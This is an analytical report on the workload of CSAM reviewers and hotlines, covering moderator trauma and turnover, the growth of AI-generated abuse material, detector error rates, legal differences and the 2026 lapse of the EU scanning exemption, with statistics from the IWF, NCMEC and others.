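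Facebook moderation in Kenya has led to larger claims. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had assessed 144 of them and diagnosed PTSD in every one, severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. They were suing their former employers, so the figure doesn't measure how common PTSD is among moderators. But most had left the work at least a year earlier, so surveys of current moderators would have missed them.

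Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, allowing the cases to proceed towards trial. By the end of 2024, no court had decided whether the companies were liable.

Moderators whom a platform employs directly also face this risk, and Microsoft employees have sued the company over the same kind of work. But outsourcing makes it harder for moderators to find out who is responsible for them, because the platform decides what they see while the contractor sets their hours and pays for their counselling.

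### What limits and turnover do to a team of 20

Suppose, for illustration, that a team has 20 reviewers who each work eight hours a day for 220 days a year, but are allowed to view material for only four of those hours. A quarter of them leave each year. Each vacancy takes three months to fill, and the replacement then needs six months of training before reviewing alone. During that training, an experienced colleague spends a quarter of their viewing time supervising.

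| | Viewing hours a year |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers viewing for the whole working day | 35,200 |
| With a four-hour limit | 17,600 |
| After training time for five replacements | 15,400 |
| After three months' vacancy for each post | 14,300 |
| After supervision of the trainees | 13,750 |

The team delivers 39% of the hours in the first row, and does the work of fewer than 16 trained reviewers who each view for four hours. In general,

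*H* = *Nhd*(1 − *qL*)

where *H* is the team's viewing hours in a year, *N* the number of posts, *h* the daily limit in hours, *d* the working days, *q* the share of staff who leave each year and *L* the fraction of a reviewer's year that each departure costs. Here *L* is 0.875, made up of 0.5 for training, 0.25 for the vacancy and 0.125 for supervision. Each departure therefore costs 770 viewing hours.

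Reducing departures from five a year to three would gain the employer 1,540 hours, as much as adding two posts. That gain would justify spending a good deal on counselling and better management. A weekly hour with a counsellor need not reduce viewing time, because reviewers can attend during the half of the day when they are not viewing.

Raising the limit to five hours would gain more, about 3,440 hours, if turnover stayed the same. Between eight and nine people would have to leave each year to cancel that gain. Two of the studies that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed link higher stress to a stronger intention to leave, but none of the studies described here measured how many more people actually resign when daily viewing increases. An employer who cares only about output could therefore argue for longer hours. The main reason for a limit, however, is the duty not to injure staff, and someone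 with PTSD may stay in the job for years without appearing in the turnover figures.

The limit may also reduce review capacity much less than the table suggests. A moderator who only views flagged files loses half the day to the limit, but a forensic examiner who spends 40% of the day viewing does so for 3.2 hours and never reaches it. A team that shares the viewing and the other forensic work could keep everyone under four hours without idle time, though this would require more training.

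Training time also makes it hard to respond to a sudden rise in reports. If the team hired five extra reviewers to clear a backlog, the recruits would review nothing on their own for six months, and supervising them would take 550 viewing hours from the existing staff. After that, the five would add 2,200 hours every half-year. Recruiting only after a backlog appears will therefore make it grow faster at first.

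## Handling AI-generated material in a system built to match known files

AI-generated material, meaning CSAM wholly made or altered with generative AI, could grow much faster than the teams that review it, because software can produce a new image in seconds and new reviewers take months to train. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) warns that it could overwhelm hotlines and police forces that already have too much to do. So far the files are few compared with everything else reviewers receive, and the greater difficulty is deciding, for each new file, whether there is a real child to find.

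### Why generated files add so much viewing

A newly generated image is not on any hash list, and even a perceptual hash cannot link a new scene to an old one. Only a classifier can flag the image, and a person then has to check it. Adding its hash to a list afterwards may save little work, because someone who wants more material can generate another image instead of sharing an old one.

In NCMEC's figures for 2025, 48% of reported images were unique. At that share, reviewers look at 480 of every 1,000 reported images and software handles the 520 repeats. If 200 generated images are added, all different, the volume rises by 20% but the number of unique images rises by 42%, to 680. In general, if a share *u* of the files is unique and new files, all unique, arrive in a quantity equal to a share *g* of the old volume, the reviewers' load grows by *g*/*u*. Only 28% of reported videos are unique,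 so the same 20% would increase the number of videos to view by more than 70%.

The true increase could be even larger. If reviewers had already labelled a third of the 480 unique images in earlier years, they would have had only 320 left to view, and 200 more would raise that number by 63%.

Generated images also slow the review of real ones, because an analyst can no longer assume a new image is a photograph. At ten seconds each, the original 480 images take 80 minutes. If checking for signs of AI adds ten seconds to each of the 680 images, the work takes 227 minutes, nearly three times as long.

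### How much has arrived

The IWF identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF's total for the two years is 15,036, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all still images. Images therefore fell by about a third, to 4,586 in 2025. In IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts suggest that people who make this material may have moved from images to video as the tools improved.

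Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The increase looks more dramatic than it is because the annual count had fallen in 2025 from roughly 7,000 in 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, or 1.8 times the 2024 figure. The half-year count excludes videos, which had grown fastest.

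AI-generated files were a small share of the abuse material the IWF confirmed in 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 1% of the 449,298 confirmed images were AI-generated. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts the share at about 5% for videos, or 3,443 of 63,682. At ten seconds per image and a minute per video, viewing the AI-generated files would have taken about 70 hours, compared with about 2,300 hours for all the confirmed files.

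The IWF calls its count a partial view because its analysts cannot go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces. The count also depends on where they choose to search and what the public sends them. Reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. The number of files grew much more slowly, so the average report contained fewer than half as many files in 2025 as in 2024.

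NCMEC counts reports with some link to generative AI, a much broader category. It received 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned training data. The remaining 400,000 or so are about 2% of the year's other reports.

Few of the 400,000 reports clearly concern generated images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says about 145,000 were about users who gave an AI tool a CSAM file, to alter it or engage with it in some way, without a text prompt. Another 30,000 were about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt in an attempt to generate CSAM. Only 7,000 were about users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. So in most of the reports where AI's role is clear, someone uploaded a file, which hash matching can detect if it is a copy of a known one.

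One version of the page lists 133,000 reports that did not show how AI was used, but its categories total only about 330,000. The other version lists more than 200,000 such reports, and its categories total almost exactly 400,000. The second version is probably the correction, though NCMEC does not explain the change. If so, about half of the reports do not show what AI had to do with the case, and somebody has to work that out or leave it unknown.

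| What the organisation counted | Number | Compared with the whole |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images the IWF confirmed in 2025 | 4,586 | 1% of its confirmed images |
| AI-generated videos the IWF confirmed in 2025 | 3,443 | 5% of its confirmed videos |
| AI-linked reports to NCMEC in 2025, without Amazon's | about 400,000 | 2% of reports, without Amazon's |
| Files that NCMEC staff labelled AI-generated, 2023 to 2025 | 158,000 | about 1% of the files staff labelled in 2025, even if all dated from that year |

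*2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), from Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, gives an 8,411% rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM "globally". That matches the increase from 4,700 to 400,000 in NCMEC's count of AI-linked reports, so the figure comes from there. It is defensible to call the rise global, since most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States, but not to describe the reports as AI-generated CSAM, because half of them do not establish what role AI played. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make the numbers look like a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

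INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) mentions a 2,000% increase since 2023 at some member hotlines, mostly in animated, computer-generated or stylised pictures. INHOPE gives no counts, so a hotline could have gone from 10 such pictures to 210. INHOPE's figure also includes cartoons, which the IWF's count of realistic material leaves out.

Some of the growth may come from better labelling. Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Light Index*, Childlight's separate update on online abuse, note that analysts may be getting better at recognising this material. In the database INHOPE's hotlines share, a file has no "virtual" label until an analyst adds one, and analysts can also record that they cannot tell. A hotline that starts using the label carefully will show a rise even if nothing else changes.

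Non-AI material has added to hotlines' workload faster than AI-generated material has. INHOPE's hotlines recorded 785,322 reports in 2023 and about 2.5 million in 2024. Stevenson and colleagues describe how a new Bulgarian member sent 1.6 million of the 2024 reports after searching a small number of forums. One hotline's choice of where to search added about 200 times as many reports as the IWF found AI-generated files in a year.

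### Whether there is a child to find

When a new image arrives, police want to know whether a child is in danger and where. Generated images can lead officers to search for a child who does not exist, or to dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic. A needless search wastes days of work and delays other cases, while a wrongful dismissal can leave a child with an abuser.

The usual triage rules prioritise new and violent images. Generated files are nearly always new and tend to be more extreme, so they move towards the front of the queue. The IWF put 65% of its AI-generated videos in category A, the most serious, against 43% of its other videos. As a result, AI-generated videos made up about 8% of its category A videos but 5% of all its videos. The most common age group in the generated images was seven to ten, compared with 11 to 13 in the rest.

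Police cannot solve the problem by moving generated images to the back of the review queue, because many of them show real children. NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child. A generated image of a real child may be the first sign that an adult nearby has a sexual interest in that child.

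Childlight wants agencies to keep separate records of fully synthetic images, altered depictions of identifiable children, and images that mix real and synthetic elements. The distinction matters to someone sorting a queue because each kind of file implies something different about a child.

| The file | Is there a child to protect? | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of abuse that looks synthetic | Yes, perhaps in danger now | Other images from the same place; data embedded in the file |
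| A new generated image of a known victim | Police may have found the child long ago, but the new image does fresh harm | An analyst who recognises the victim |
| An altered picture of a classmate or neighbour | Yes, and the person who made it often knows the child | The child's own report; the original picture |
| A child who does not exist | Not in the picture, though its maker may have access to children | The maker's account; the AI company's records |

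The IWF uses the name Olivia for a survivor its analysts know well. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and she is now in her twenties. Offenders still use AI to make new images of her as a child. An analyst who recognises Olivia knows there is no girl to rescue, but an officer who doesn't could spend days looking for one. She is still a victim of the new images, and reviewers need to get them removed.

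Cases among classmates are usually easier to understand but still take a lot of work. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that make nude pictures from ordinary ones, and 11 boys were involved in making the images or passing them on. The victims are already known, but someone has to talk to all 31 children and their parents. At half an hour per family, that would take about 16 hours, far longer than viewing the images.

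British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the charity Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports that included some imagery the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of the 420 reports and 221 of the 397. Children label the imagery as fake themselves, and the label covers any kind of editing as well as AI. It has been available only since 2025, so part of the rise may be due to more children noticing it.

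These reports save analysts time because the child has already told them that the picture shows a real person and that the scene never happened. A few children may call a genuine picture fake out of embarrassment, but the IWF can block an illegal image either way.

### How analysts tell generated images from photographs

*'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that IWF analysts label a file as AI-generated on one of three grounds: the picture contains an obvious mistake, the victim says it is fake, or its maker left information about how it was made. If none of these applies, the file counts as real. A convincing fake by an anonymous maker is therefore counted as a photograph, so the IWF's count of generated material is probably too low.

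Visual clues are becoming less useful for spotting synthetic images. Analysts used to cite an overly polished look, but in 2025 the IWF found that many generated images were now grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that staff can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place.

That method depends on long experience and cannot work for a child nobody has identified. When experienced analysts resign, they take this knowledge with them, and training recruits cannot quickly replace it. The method also leaves the most uncertainty about images of unknown children, where a mistake could do the most harm.

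Companies identify few of the AI-generated files themselves. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies marked just over 11,000, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. If an analyst took one minute to judge each of the other 147,000 or so, NCMEC spent about 2,450 hours on them. Some companies may have been unable to tell, particularly when they reported files automatically. Companies also disagree about what the option on the form means.

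### What detection software would have to achieve

Detection software uses the traces left by image generators to estimate whether a picture is synthetic. It tends to be less accurate on pictures from generators it was not trained on, and on copies that a platform has resized or compressed. Even a good detector has the same base-rate problem as CSAM classifiers, but here a false alarm means that a picture of a real child is set aside as synthetic.

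Suppose a hotline has 10,000 abuse images, 1% of them AI-generated, as at the IWF in 2025. Its detector correctly flags 90% of the generated images as synthetic and wrongly flags 2% of the photographs. These error rates are invented, but many buyers would think them respectable. The detector flags 90 generated images and 198 photographs, so 69% of the flagged images show real children. If the hotline stopped searching for the children in flagged images, it would avoid 90 pointless searches but also stop looking for the real children in 198 photographs.

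The same detector would look much better if half the images were generated. It would flag 4,500 generated images and 100 photographs, so only about 2% of its flags would be wrong, though those 100 photographs would still show real children. A test on equal numbers of real and generated pictures can therefore produce an impressive result that means little for a hotline today.

At the current 1% share, the hotline could keep wrong flags below 1% only if the detector mistook fewer than about one real photograph in 11,000 for a fake. Showing that a detector is that accurate would require testing it on around 33,000 real photographs without an error. The photographs would have to be CSAM, since a detector that does well on holiday pictures may not do well on badly lit images from a bedroom. Few organisations may lawfully hold such a collection, but the IWF can, so it could run the test. A supplier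 should report the error rate on real photographs separately from the share of fakes detected, and repeat the test whenever a major new image generator appears.

A detector with a 2% error rate can still help analysts choose which images to examine more closely. The hotline's analysts could spend five minutes on each of its 288 flagged images and finish in 24 hours, whereas examining all 10,000 that way would take more than 800 hours. They would still catch most of the generated images, but they would need other evidence before deciding that no child was involved.

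### What to do with the files in the queue

The safest rule is to treat every new image as real until someone shows otherwise, and the IWF's labelling method already amounts to this. How much police time the rule wastes depends on the share of new images that are generated. Stevenson and colleagues put the share of hotline material that is already known at upwards of 45%. If that holds for the IWF and all the generated images are new, generated images make up about 2% of its new images. If each search for an unknown child takes 40 hours, police would then spend about 41 hours for each real child they searched for. They would spend 80 hours if half the new images were generated, and 400 if nine in ten were. The rule adds little work now but could come to require more hours than police have, so agencies should track the share of generated files among new images rather than the total number.

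A separate queue would let specialists handle generated files and stop those files from holding up other cases, but staff may come to treat it as low priority. If the hotline in the example sent every flagged image there, most of the pictures in it would show real children. A person should therefore decide what goes in, based on whether a child needs help now. A fully synthetic image by an anonymous maker can wait longer than most. An altered picture of a girl at a local school should go to the front of the ordinary queue, even though AI made it. Managers could also have a second analyst recheck a random sample of the separate queue to find misplaced photographs.

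Agencies can also share hashes of generated files. The IWF already adds realistic generated images to its main hash list, and non-photographic ones, such as cartoons, to a separate list. Stevenson and colleagues doubt that special hash sets for AI-generated CSAM can be sustained, given how much of it AI can produce.

Whether sharing saves reviewers work depends on the average number of later copies per file. If an agency reviews each file three times before listing it, as NCMEC does, listing 1,000 generated files takes 2,000 views beyond the first view of each file. If one file in 20 later turns up 100 times, matching saves 5,000 views, more than the extra reviews required. If only one in 100 does, it saves 1,000 views, fewer than the extra reviews required. An agency short of reviewers could do the extra reviews only when a file appears a second time, though platforms would then be slower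 to block new material.

A shared label may be more useful than the hash itself. If one police force has established that a picture is synthetic, labelling its hash as such would save the next force a 40-hour search. But if the label were wrong, every force that received it would dismiss the same real child. The label should therefore give the reason for it, so that officers can tell whether it rests on a victim's statement or an analyst's impression, and agencies should be able to withdraw it quickly.

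Provenance marks are records of origin that a generator or editing program attaches to its output, either as data stored with the file or as a watermark in the picture. A mark can show within a second that AI was involved. A missing mark does not show that a file was made without AI, because not every tool adds one and files often lose their embedded data as they circulate. The IWF sometimes finds details of the software in generated images, but often finds none. A marked picture may still show a real child, because the software may have altered a photograph of one.

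The company that runs an AI tool often has more information than any mark can show. It may have the user's prompt, the picture the user uploaded and the picture the tool produced. An analyst who receives all three in the company's report can see at once whether a photograph of a real child was the starting point. Many companies seem to leave such details out, judging by the 200,000 or more reports that do not show how AI was involved. Requiring companies to include them would take no extra reviewers at NCMEC, but it would not help with tools that people run on their own computers.

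### How the law changes what reviewers must decide

British law treats a generated image that looks like a photograph in the same way as a photograph, so an analyst can decide that a realistic image is illegal without knowing whether the child exists. Cartoons and other non-photographic images fall under a separate offence, and the analyst has to judge how realistic a picture is to decide which list it goes on. In 2025 the IWF placed 82 AI-generated items in the non-photographic category, about one for every 98 realistic ones.

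Whether the child is real matters much more in American law. Federal CSAM law covers AI-generated material that depicts a real child, but prosecutors have to use obscenity law for entirely generated material. One federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated CSAM. American investigators may therefore need to establish whether the child is real to know which charge is available, even when no child is in danger.

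As of March 2026, laws on AI-generated CSAM differed between European Union member states, and negotiators were working on a directive that would criminalise it across the bloc. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported Operation Cumberland, in which police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in a case against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. Europol said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

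Some animated or stylised pictures are legal and others are not, so analysts at INHOPE's members have to view each one to find out, and a legal picture can take as long as an illegal one. If a country banned all such material, its analysts would be spared some of these decisions, but its police would have more cases that involve no identifiable child. A ban on only images of real children would lead to fewer cases, but each would require proof that the child exists.

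Defendants may also claim in court that AI made a genuine photograph, an argument that lawyers call the deepfake defence. The IWF reports that defendants in CSAM cases have rarely tried this so far, but experts expect more such claims as people learn what AI can do. Police can easily rebut the claim if they have identified the child. If they have not, a forensic examiner may have to show that the file came from a camera, which adds work to cases that already wait months for an examiner.

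British examiners also have more to look for on seized devices. The government has made it an offence to adapt an AI model to create abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. Software could find exact copies of known models by hash, but an examiner would still have to assess a previously unseen model.

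## Choosing where to add capacity

A minister or charity with money to spend on this system could hire analysts or investigators, pay for software that ranks reports, or press platforms to send better reports. Critics of scanning would rather platforms searched less. Each choice changes how much work reaches the next stage, so shortening one queue may lengthen another.

### Six remedies for one backlog

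The hotline in the earlier backlog example has ten analysts who finish 600 reports a day, while 660 new reports arrive each day and 15,000 are waiting. Suppose one report in ten merits an investigation, police can open 20 cases a day, and one investigation in 20 leads to a child in current danger. The analysts then find 60 cases a day, three times as many as the police can open, and the police reach about one child a day.

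The table applies each remedy separately. The sizes of the changes are invented, except for the 58% in the last row.

| Remedy | Assumed change | Working days to clear the backlog | Cases opened a day | Children reached a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Never; it grows by 60 a day | 20 | 1 |
| More analysts | Two extra | 250 | 20 | 1 |
| Better reports | Unusable reports fall, cutting arrivals by 20% | 208 | 20 | 1 |
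| Stricter thresholds | Arrivals fall by 15%, real cases by 5% | 385 | 20 | 1 |
| Better ranking | Police pick dangerous cases twice as often | Never | 20 | 2 |
| More investigators | Twice as many | Never | 40 | 2 |
| Less scanning | Arrivals fall by 58%, as EU reports did after December 2020 | 46 | 20 | 1 |

The four remedies that clear the backlog reach no additional children, because the police were already opening as many cases as they could. Better ranking and more investigators each double the number of children reached, but the hotline's queue keeps growing.

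### More analysts, better reports or stricter thresholds

The best argument for hiring analysts is that it reduces delay. If a report waits five weeks at the hotline, it may reach a detective after the internet provider has deleted the record that would have identified the suspect. Hiring can also be cheap for a small unit. Austria's federal unit would need fewer than two more full-time staff to bring the load per officer back to its 2023 level.

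Hiring reduces the backlog more slowly than the table suggests. If the two new analysts need six months of training, the backlog grows to 22,500 before they start, and the hotline takes about two years from the day it hires them to clear it. The police queue also grows faster, because twelve analysts find 72 cases a day and the police still open 20. Over 250 days, twelve analysts pass on 3,000 more cases than ten would have.

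Improving reports requires no new reviewers, and most of the cost falls on the companies that submit poor ones. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarizes a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, recommends that platforms assign engineers to NCMEC's reporting software so that every relevant field is filled in.

A funder should check whether a promised 20% cut applies to all reports or only to unusable ones. If half of all reports are unusable and platforms eliminate a fifth of those, arrivals fall by only 10%, to 594 a day. The hotline would then process six more reports a day than it received and need ten years to clear its backlog. With the full 20% cut, analysts would have time for about 72 more reports a day once the backlog was gone. They could use that time to link reports about the same suspect, which might eventually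 help police choose which cases to pursue.

A stricter threshold requires no public money, and a platform can change it at once. Officers who complain about junk reports would notice the difference within days. But in the example, the change loses about three real cases a day, and roughly every six days one of the lost cases involves a child in danger. It also affects only reports that come from classifiers. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) makes the main argument against raising thresholds too far: lists of known files exist only because somebody first detected and confirmed material that was unknown.

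### Better ranking or more investigators

The Stanford researchers, writing in Lawfare, single out officers' difficulty in prioritizing reports. They want a large expansion of NCMEC's technical staff, who often leave for better-paid jobs at technology companies.

Ranking only reorders the cases analysts have found. The 60 cases a day in the example include three children in danger, so even a perfect ranking could not lead police to more than three. If police also doubled the number of cases they opened and kept the better hit rate, they could handle enough cases to reach four children a day, but the analysts would still be finding only three. Hiring two more analysts would lead police to more children only at that point.

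The BDK, a German detectives' union, argues for more investigators in *Keine Massenüberwachung unter dem Deckmantel des Kinderschutzes* (2025), which asks for enough staff and modern technology. ECPAT Deutschland (2026), the German branch of a network against the sexual exploitation of children, wants police funding and staff to match the number of criminally relevant reports, which it calls overwhelming.

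Adding investigators creates more work for forensic examiners, who already have a year-long queue in Berlin. If police opened 20 more cases a day and searched a home in a quarter of them, they would carry out five more searches a day. At seven devices per home, about the average in the Massachusetts sweep, those searches would bring in 35 devices a day. If each device took an examiner two days, the force would need 70 more examiners to keep up. A minister who pays only for detectives may therefore see more searches at first, but more convictions only later, if at all.

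### The dispute over how much to scan

The civil-liberties objection applies however well the software works. DSK (2026), the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, objects to blanket scanning of private messages without a specific reason. It argues that only a concrete reason arising from the conduct of the person being monitored can justify reading private communication, and that chats deserve the same protection as letters. Very few of the people whose messages platforms scan have given such a reason.

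The practical objection concerns police time. The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022, and some versions would have made scanning compulsory. Dirk Peglow, who chairs the BDK, predicted in October 2025 that this would considerably increase reports, many of them irrelevant to the criminal law, and overload police without raising their success rate. Reports also harm innocent people, including the two American fathers and the people whose details the Irish police kept.

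Hotlines reply that software does the searching. According to the IWF, the tools flag only content that meets a set risk threshold, and nobody sees a private message unless the software has flagged it. This addresses the fear of strangers reading everyone's chats, but not the data protection authorities' objection to the search itself, and it does little to reassure someone whose lawful pictures the software flags.

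In April 2026, as the EU exemption was about to lapse, the police union BDK (2026) said that a considerable share of German investigations into abuse material begin with reports from companies' detection software. Most of these concern material in messaging services, email accounts and cloud storage. The union wanted any new law to protect at least hash matching.

The BDK's two statements are consistent, since it opposes compulsory scanning but supports letting companies scan by choice. However, it recommends the American system as one in which companies report real suspicions without monitoring everyone's communications. That description is only partly right, because most American reports depend on the largest companies choosing to scan.

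Nobody has established how many investigations start this way. Verena Mertens, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, said in a press release that about eight in ten abuse investigations do. German figures for abuse material suggest a much lower share. In 2024, the BKA passed about 16,000 cases from NCMEC reports to the states, while police recorded about 52,500 cases involving material that showed children or teenagers. If each transferred case became one recorded case, NCMEC reports would account for about three in ten. Some transfers may have led to several cases, and Mertens may have meant a wider group of countries or offences, but the gap is large.

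In the backlog example, cutting scanning by 58% would reduce the cases arriving each day from 66 to 28, still more than the 20 that police can open. If officers chose cases no better than they do now, they would reach one child a day either way, which supports the critics. With better ranking, they could reach two children a day before the cut but only 1.4 after it, because the remaining reports would lead to no more than that. Scanning therefore helps police more when they can tell which reports matter.

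Some benefits of scanning don't depend on police. Hash matching can get a known picture removed without any investigation, and Antje Monshausen of ECPAT Deutschland argues that victims relive the abuse each time someone views or shares the images. Broad scanning matters less for removing known pictures than for finding new victims, and hash matching rarely sends reviewers lawful pictures. A minister worried about false reports could protect hash matching and restrict classifiers, which is close to what the BDK wants.

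Encryption raises the same dispute. The IWF favours checking files against a hash list before a messaging app encrypts them, and compares this to scanning for malware. Such a check could block known files without creating work for reviewers. Peglow has rejected automated scans on millions of people's phones, and the EU's renewed exemption leaves out end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

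### What happened when the EU exemption lapsed

The EU exemption that let platforms scan private messages ended on 3 April 2026. Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) had warned of a drastic fall in reports, and Daniela Behrens, interior minister of Lower Saxony, predicted that important leads would disappear or decline sharply. In May, BKA president Holger Münch said there had been a noticeable decrease since the exemption ended, and that police could not reliably make up for the loss if it continued, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*.

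Figures published in June looked much less alarming. The BKA received 91,242 NCMEC reports between January and May, according to a government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2026). That is about 604 a day, 7% more than the daily average in 2024. About 60% of the reports were criminally relevant, up from 52% in 2024, so the number of relevant reports per day rose by about a quarter.

Three of those five months came before the lapse, so its effect would show in the monthly figures, not the total. Meister describes a slight decline in the monthly figures after April, but the BKA told him that they regularly fluctuate by more than that. Münch's "noticeable" decrease and Meister's slight one may be the same decline.

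The most likely explanation for the small fall is that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning. PPC Land reports that they pledged to do so within a day of the lapse. According to Meister, they relied instead on their terms of service or on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. NCMEC had written on 3 April that platforms could no longer detect this material voluntarily in the EU. The German figures fit better with the IWF's view that the law did not explicitly prohibit detection but left companies uncertain.

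The earlier gap had a very different effect. The 58% fall after December 2020 took 18 weeks, according to the IWF. A fall that large probably means at least one of the largest companies stopped scanning.

| | December 2020 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reports | Down about 58% for EU countries | Down slightly for Germany, by June |
| What large platforms did | At least one probably stopped scanning | Four said they would continue |
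| What it can show | Reports collapse if a major platform stops | A lapse need not make platforms stop at once |
| What it cannot show | How many investigations or children police lost | What companies would do under a permanent ban |

Meister concludes from the 2026 figures that the exemption is unnecessary, but two months of German data are not enough to support that. Companies may accept the legal risk of scanning for a few months while lawmakers negotiate, then stop if the negotiations fail. Smaller companies, with fewer lawyers, may have stopped at once without much effect on the totals. The 58% figure is not a sound estimate of the 2026 lapse's effect either, because it comes from a period when the platforms behaved differently.

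The 2026 gap lasted nearly four months. EU governments adopted the renewal on 23 July, and it took effect on 31 July. NCMEC and the IWF both say it expires on 3 April 2028, while Telecompaper gave the date as 8 April. The IWF updated its account after the renewal, but the account still relies on the drop in 2020 and gives no figure for 2026. Europe-wide numbers for April to July do not seem to have been published.

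The IWF cites its own record of 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, up 7% in a year, as a reason for a permanent law. Those reports come largely from the public and its analysts' web searches, so they provide little information about what scanning private messages contributes.

Even complete report counts would not settle the main question, because neither episode produced before-and-after figures for arrests or identified children. German case statistics will not provide those figures soon, because many investigations that began, or failed to begin, in spring 2026 will affect only the 2027 statistics.

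### Funding and staff

American funding for this work comes largely from the Justice Department's Missing and Exploited Children grants, which support both NCMEC and the ICAC task forces. According to Pfefferkorn, a Senate committee proposed in July 2024 to raise the grants from $103 million to $107 million for 2025, while the House version kept the amount unchanged. The 2024 amount was about $5 for each report NCMEC received that year, and the grants also pay for work unrelated to those reports.

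An extra $4 million is a 4% rise, much less than the massive expansion the Stanford team wanted for NCMEC alone. Shared equally among the 61 task forces, it would give each about $66,000, probably too little to employ, equip and train one more investigator. The researchers expected NCMEC and the task forces to compete for funding, and asked Congress not to take NCMEC's extra money out of the task forces' budget.

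In Europe, even staff numbers can be hard to find. Austria published its five posts, but in a 2026 answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government said it could not provide information about the BKA's internal staffing. A total for the unit that handles NCMEC reports would reveal little to offenders, though there may be security reasons for keeping other details private. Without that total, members of parliament cannot tell whether the BKA needs more staff or fewer irrelevant reports.

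Some useful measures need little or no extra staff. The BDK, like Münch, wants internet providers to keep IP address records for longer. Providers would bear the cost, and their customers would lose some privacy because their records would be stored whether or not they were suspected of anything.

### What became of the Stanford recommendations

The Stanford team addressed its 2024 proposals to Congress, the platforms, NCMEC and the Supreme Court.

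| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Make platforms keep reported material for at least 180 days | The REPORT Act of 2024 set one year |
| Let platforms keep it longer if they choose | The REPORT Act allows this for combating child exploitation |
| Reduce the liability that deters cloud companies from serving NCMEC | The REPORT Act addresses part of the problem |
| Have a body other than NCMEC publish the most important report fields | The Tech Coalition released a free reporting guide in July 2024 |
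| Have platforms fill in those fields accurately | Several large companies improved their reports in 2025 and 2026, some during a Senate inquiry |
| Raise NCMEC's budget for engineers | A Senate committee proposed a 4% rise in the wider grants |
| Settle whether police may open hash matches nobody has viewed | The appeals courts remained divided after another ruling in 2024 |
| Let researchers study how reports lead to arrests and identified victims | Not done by July 2024; no such figures seem to have appeared since |

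The proposal about report fields went to a body other than NCMEC because advice from NCMEC could lead a court to treat the companies' searches as government searches. NCMEC has therefore been reluctant to put its advice in writing, and newcomers have had to learn from established companies.

Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study, notes that most of the early changes were already under way and cannot be credited to it. Congress acted quickly on changes that needed only a new rule. Proposals that needed a continuing budget or required police to disclose their results had made much less progress, and these are the ones that would help a funder choose between the remedies in the table.

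### Which outcomes to count

A funder who counts only reports will reward whoever sends or closes the most. Three other measures would be more useful.

| Outcome | What it would tell a funder | What organisations publish |
|---|---|---|
| Children identified | Whether the work protects anyone | Scattered counts and individual cases, rarely linked to the number of reports |
| Time from report to first police action | Whether urgent cases wait | Inspectors' findings on some British forces, but few regular national figures |
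| Cases closed per reviewer hour | Whether a tool or rule saves time | None of the organisations described here |

Cases closed per hour can be misleading on its own. Analysts who average eight minutes per report close 7.5 an hour. If platforms stopped sending viral memes, which take a minute each, the average time per report would rise and the rate would fall, even though the team had less work. The measure works best for comparing two ways of handling the same mix of reports.

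The number of children identified is the most important measure, but most units identify too few to judge a new tool by it. These counts vary from year to year by chance, so a 20% improvement would stand out clearly only in a unit that had been identifying about 220 children a year, which few local units do. To detect such an improvement, countries would have to pool their units' results, or several forces would have to introduce the tool at different times and compare results.

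Time to first action responds much faster. A unit that opens 500 cases a year would know within months whether the typical wait had fallen. The clock should start when the platform files the report, because otherwise a hotline can shorten its own time by passing reports on unread.

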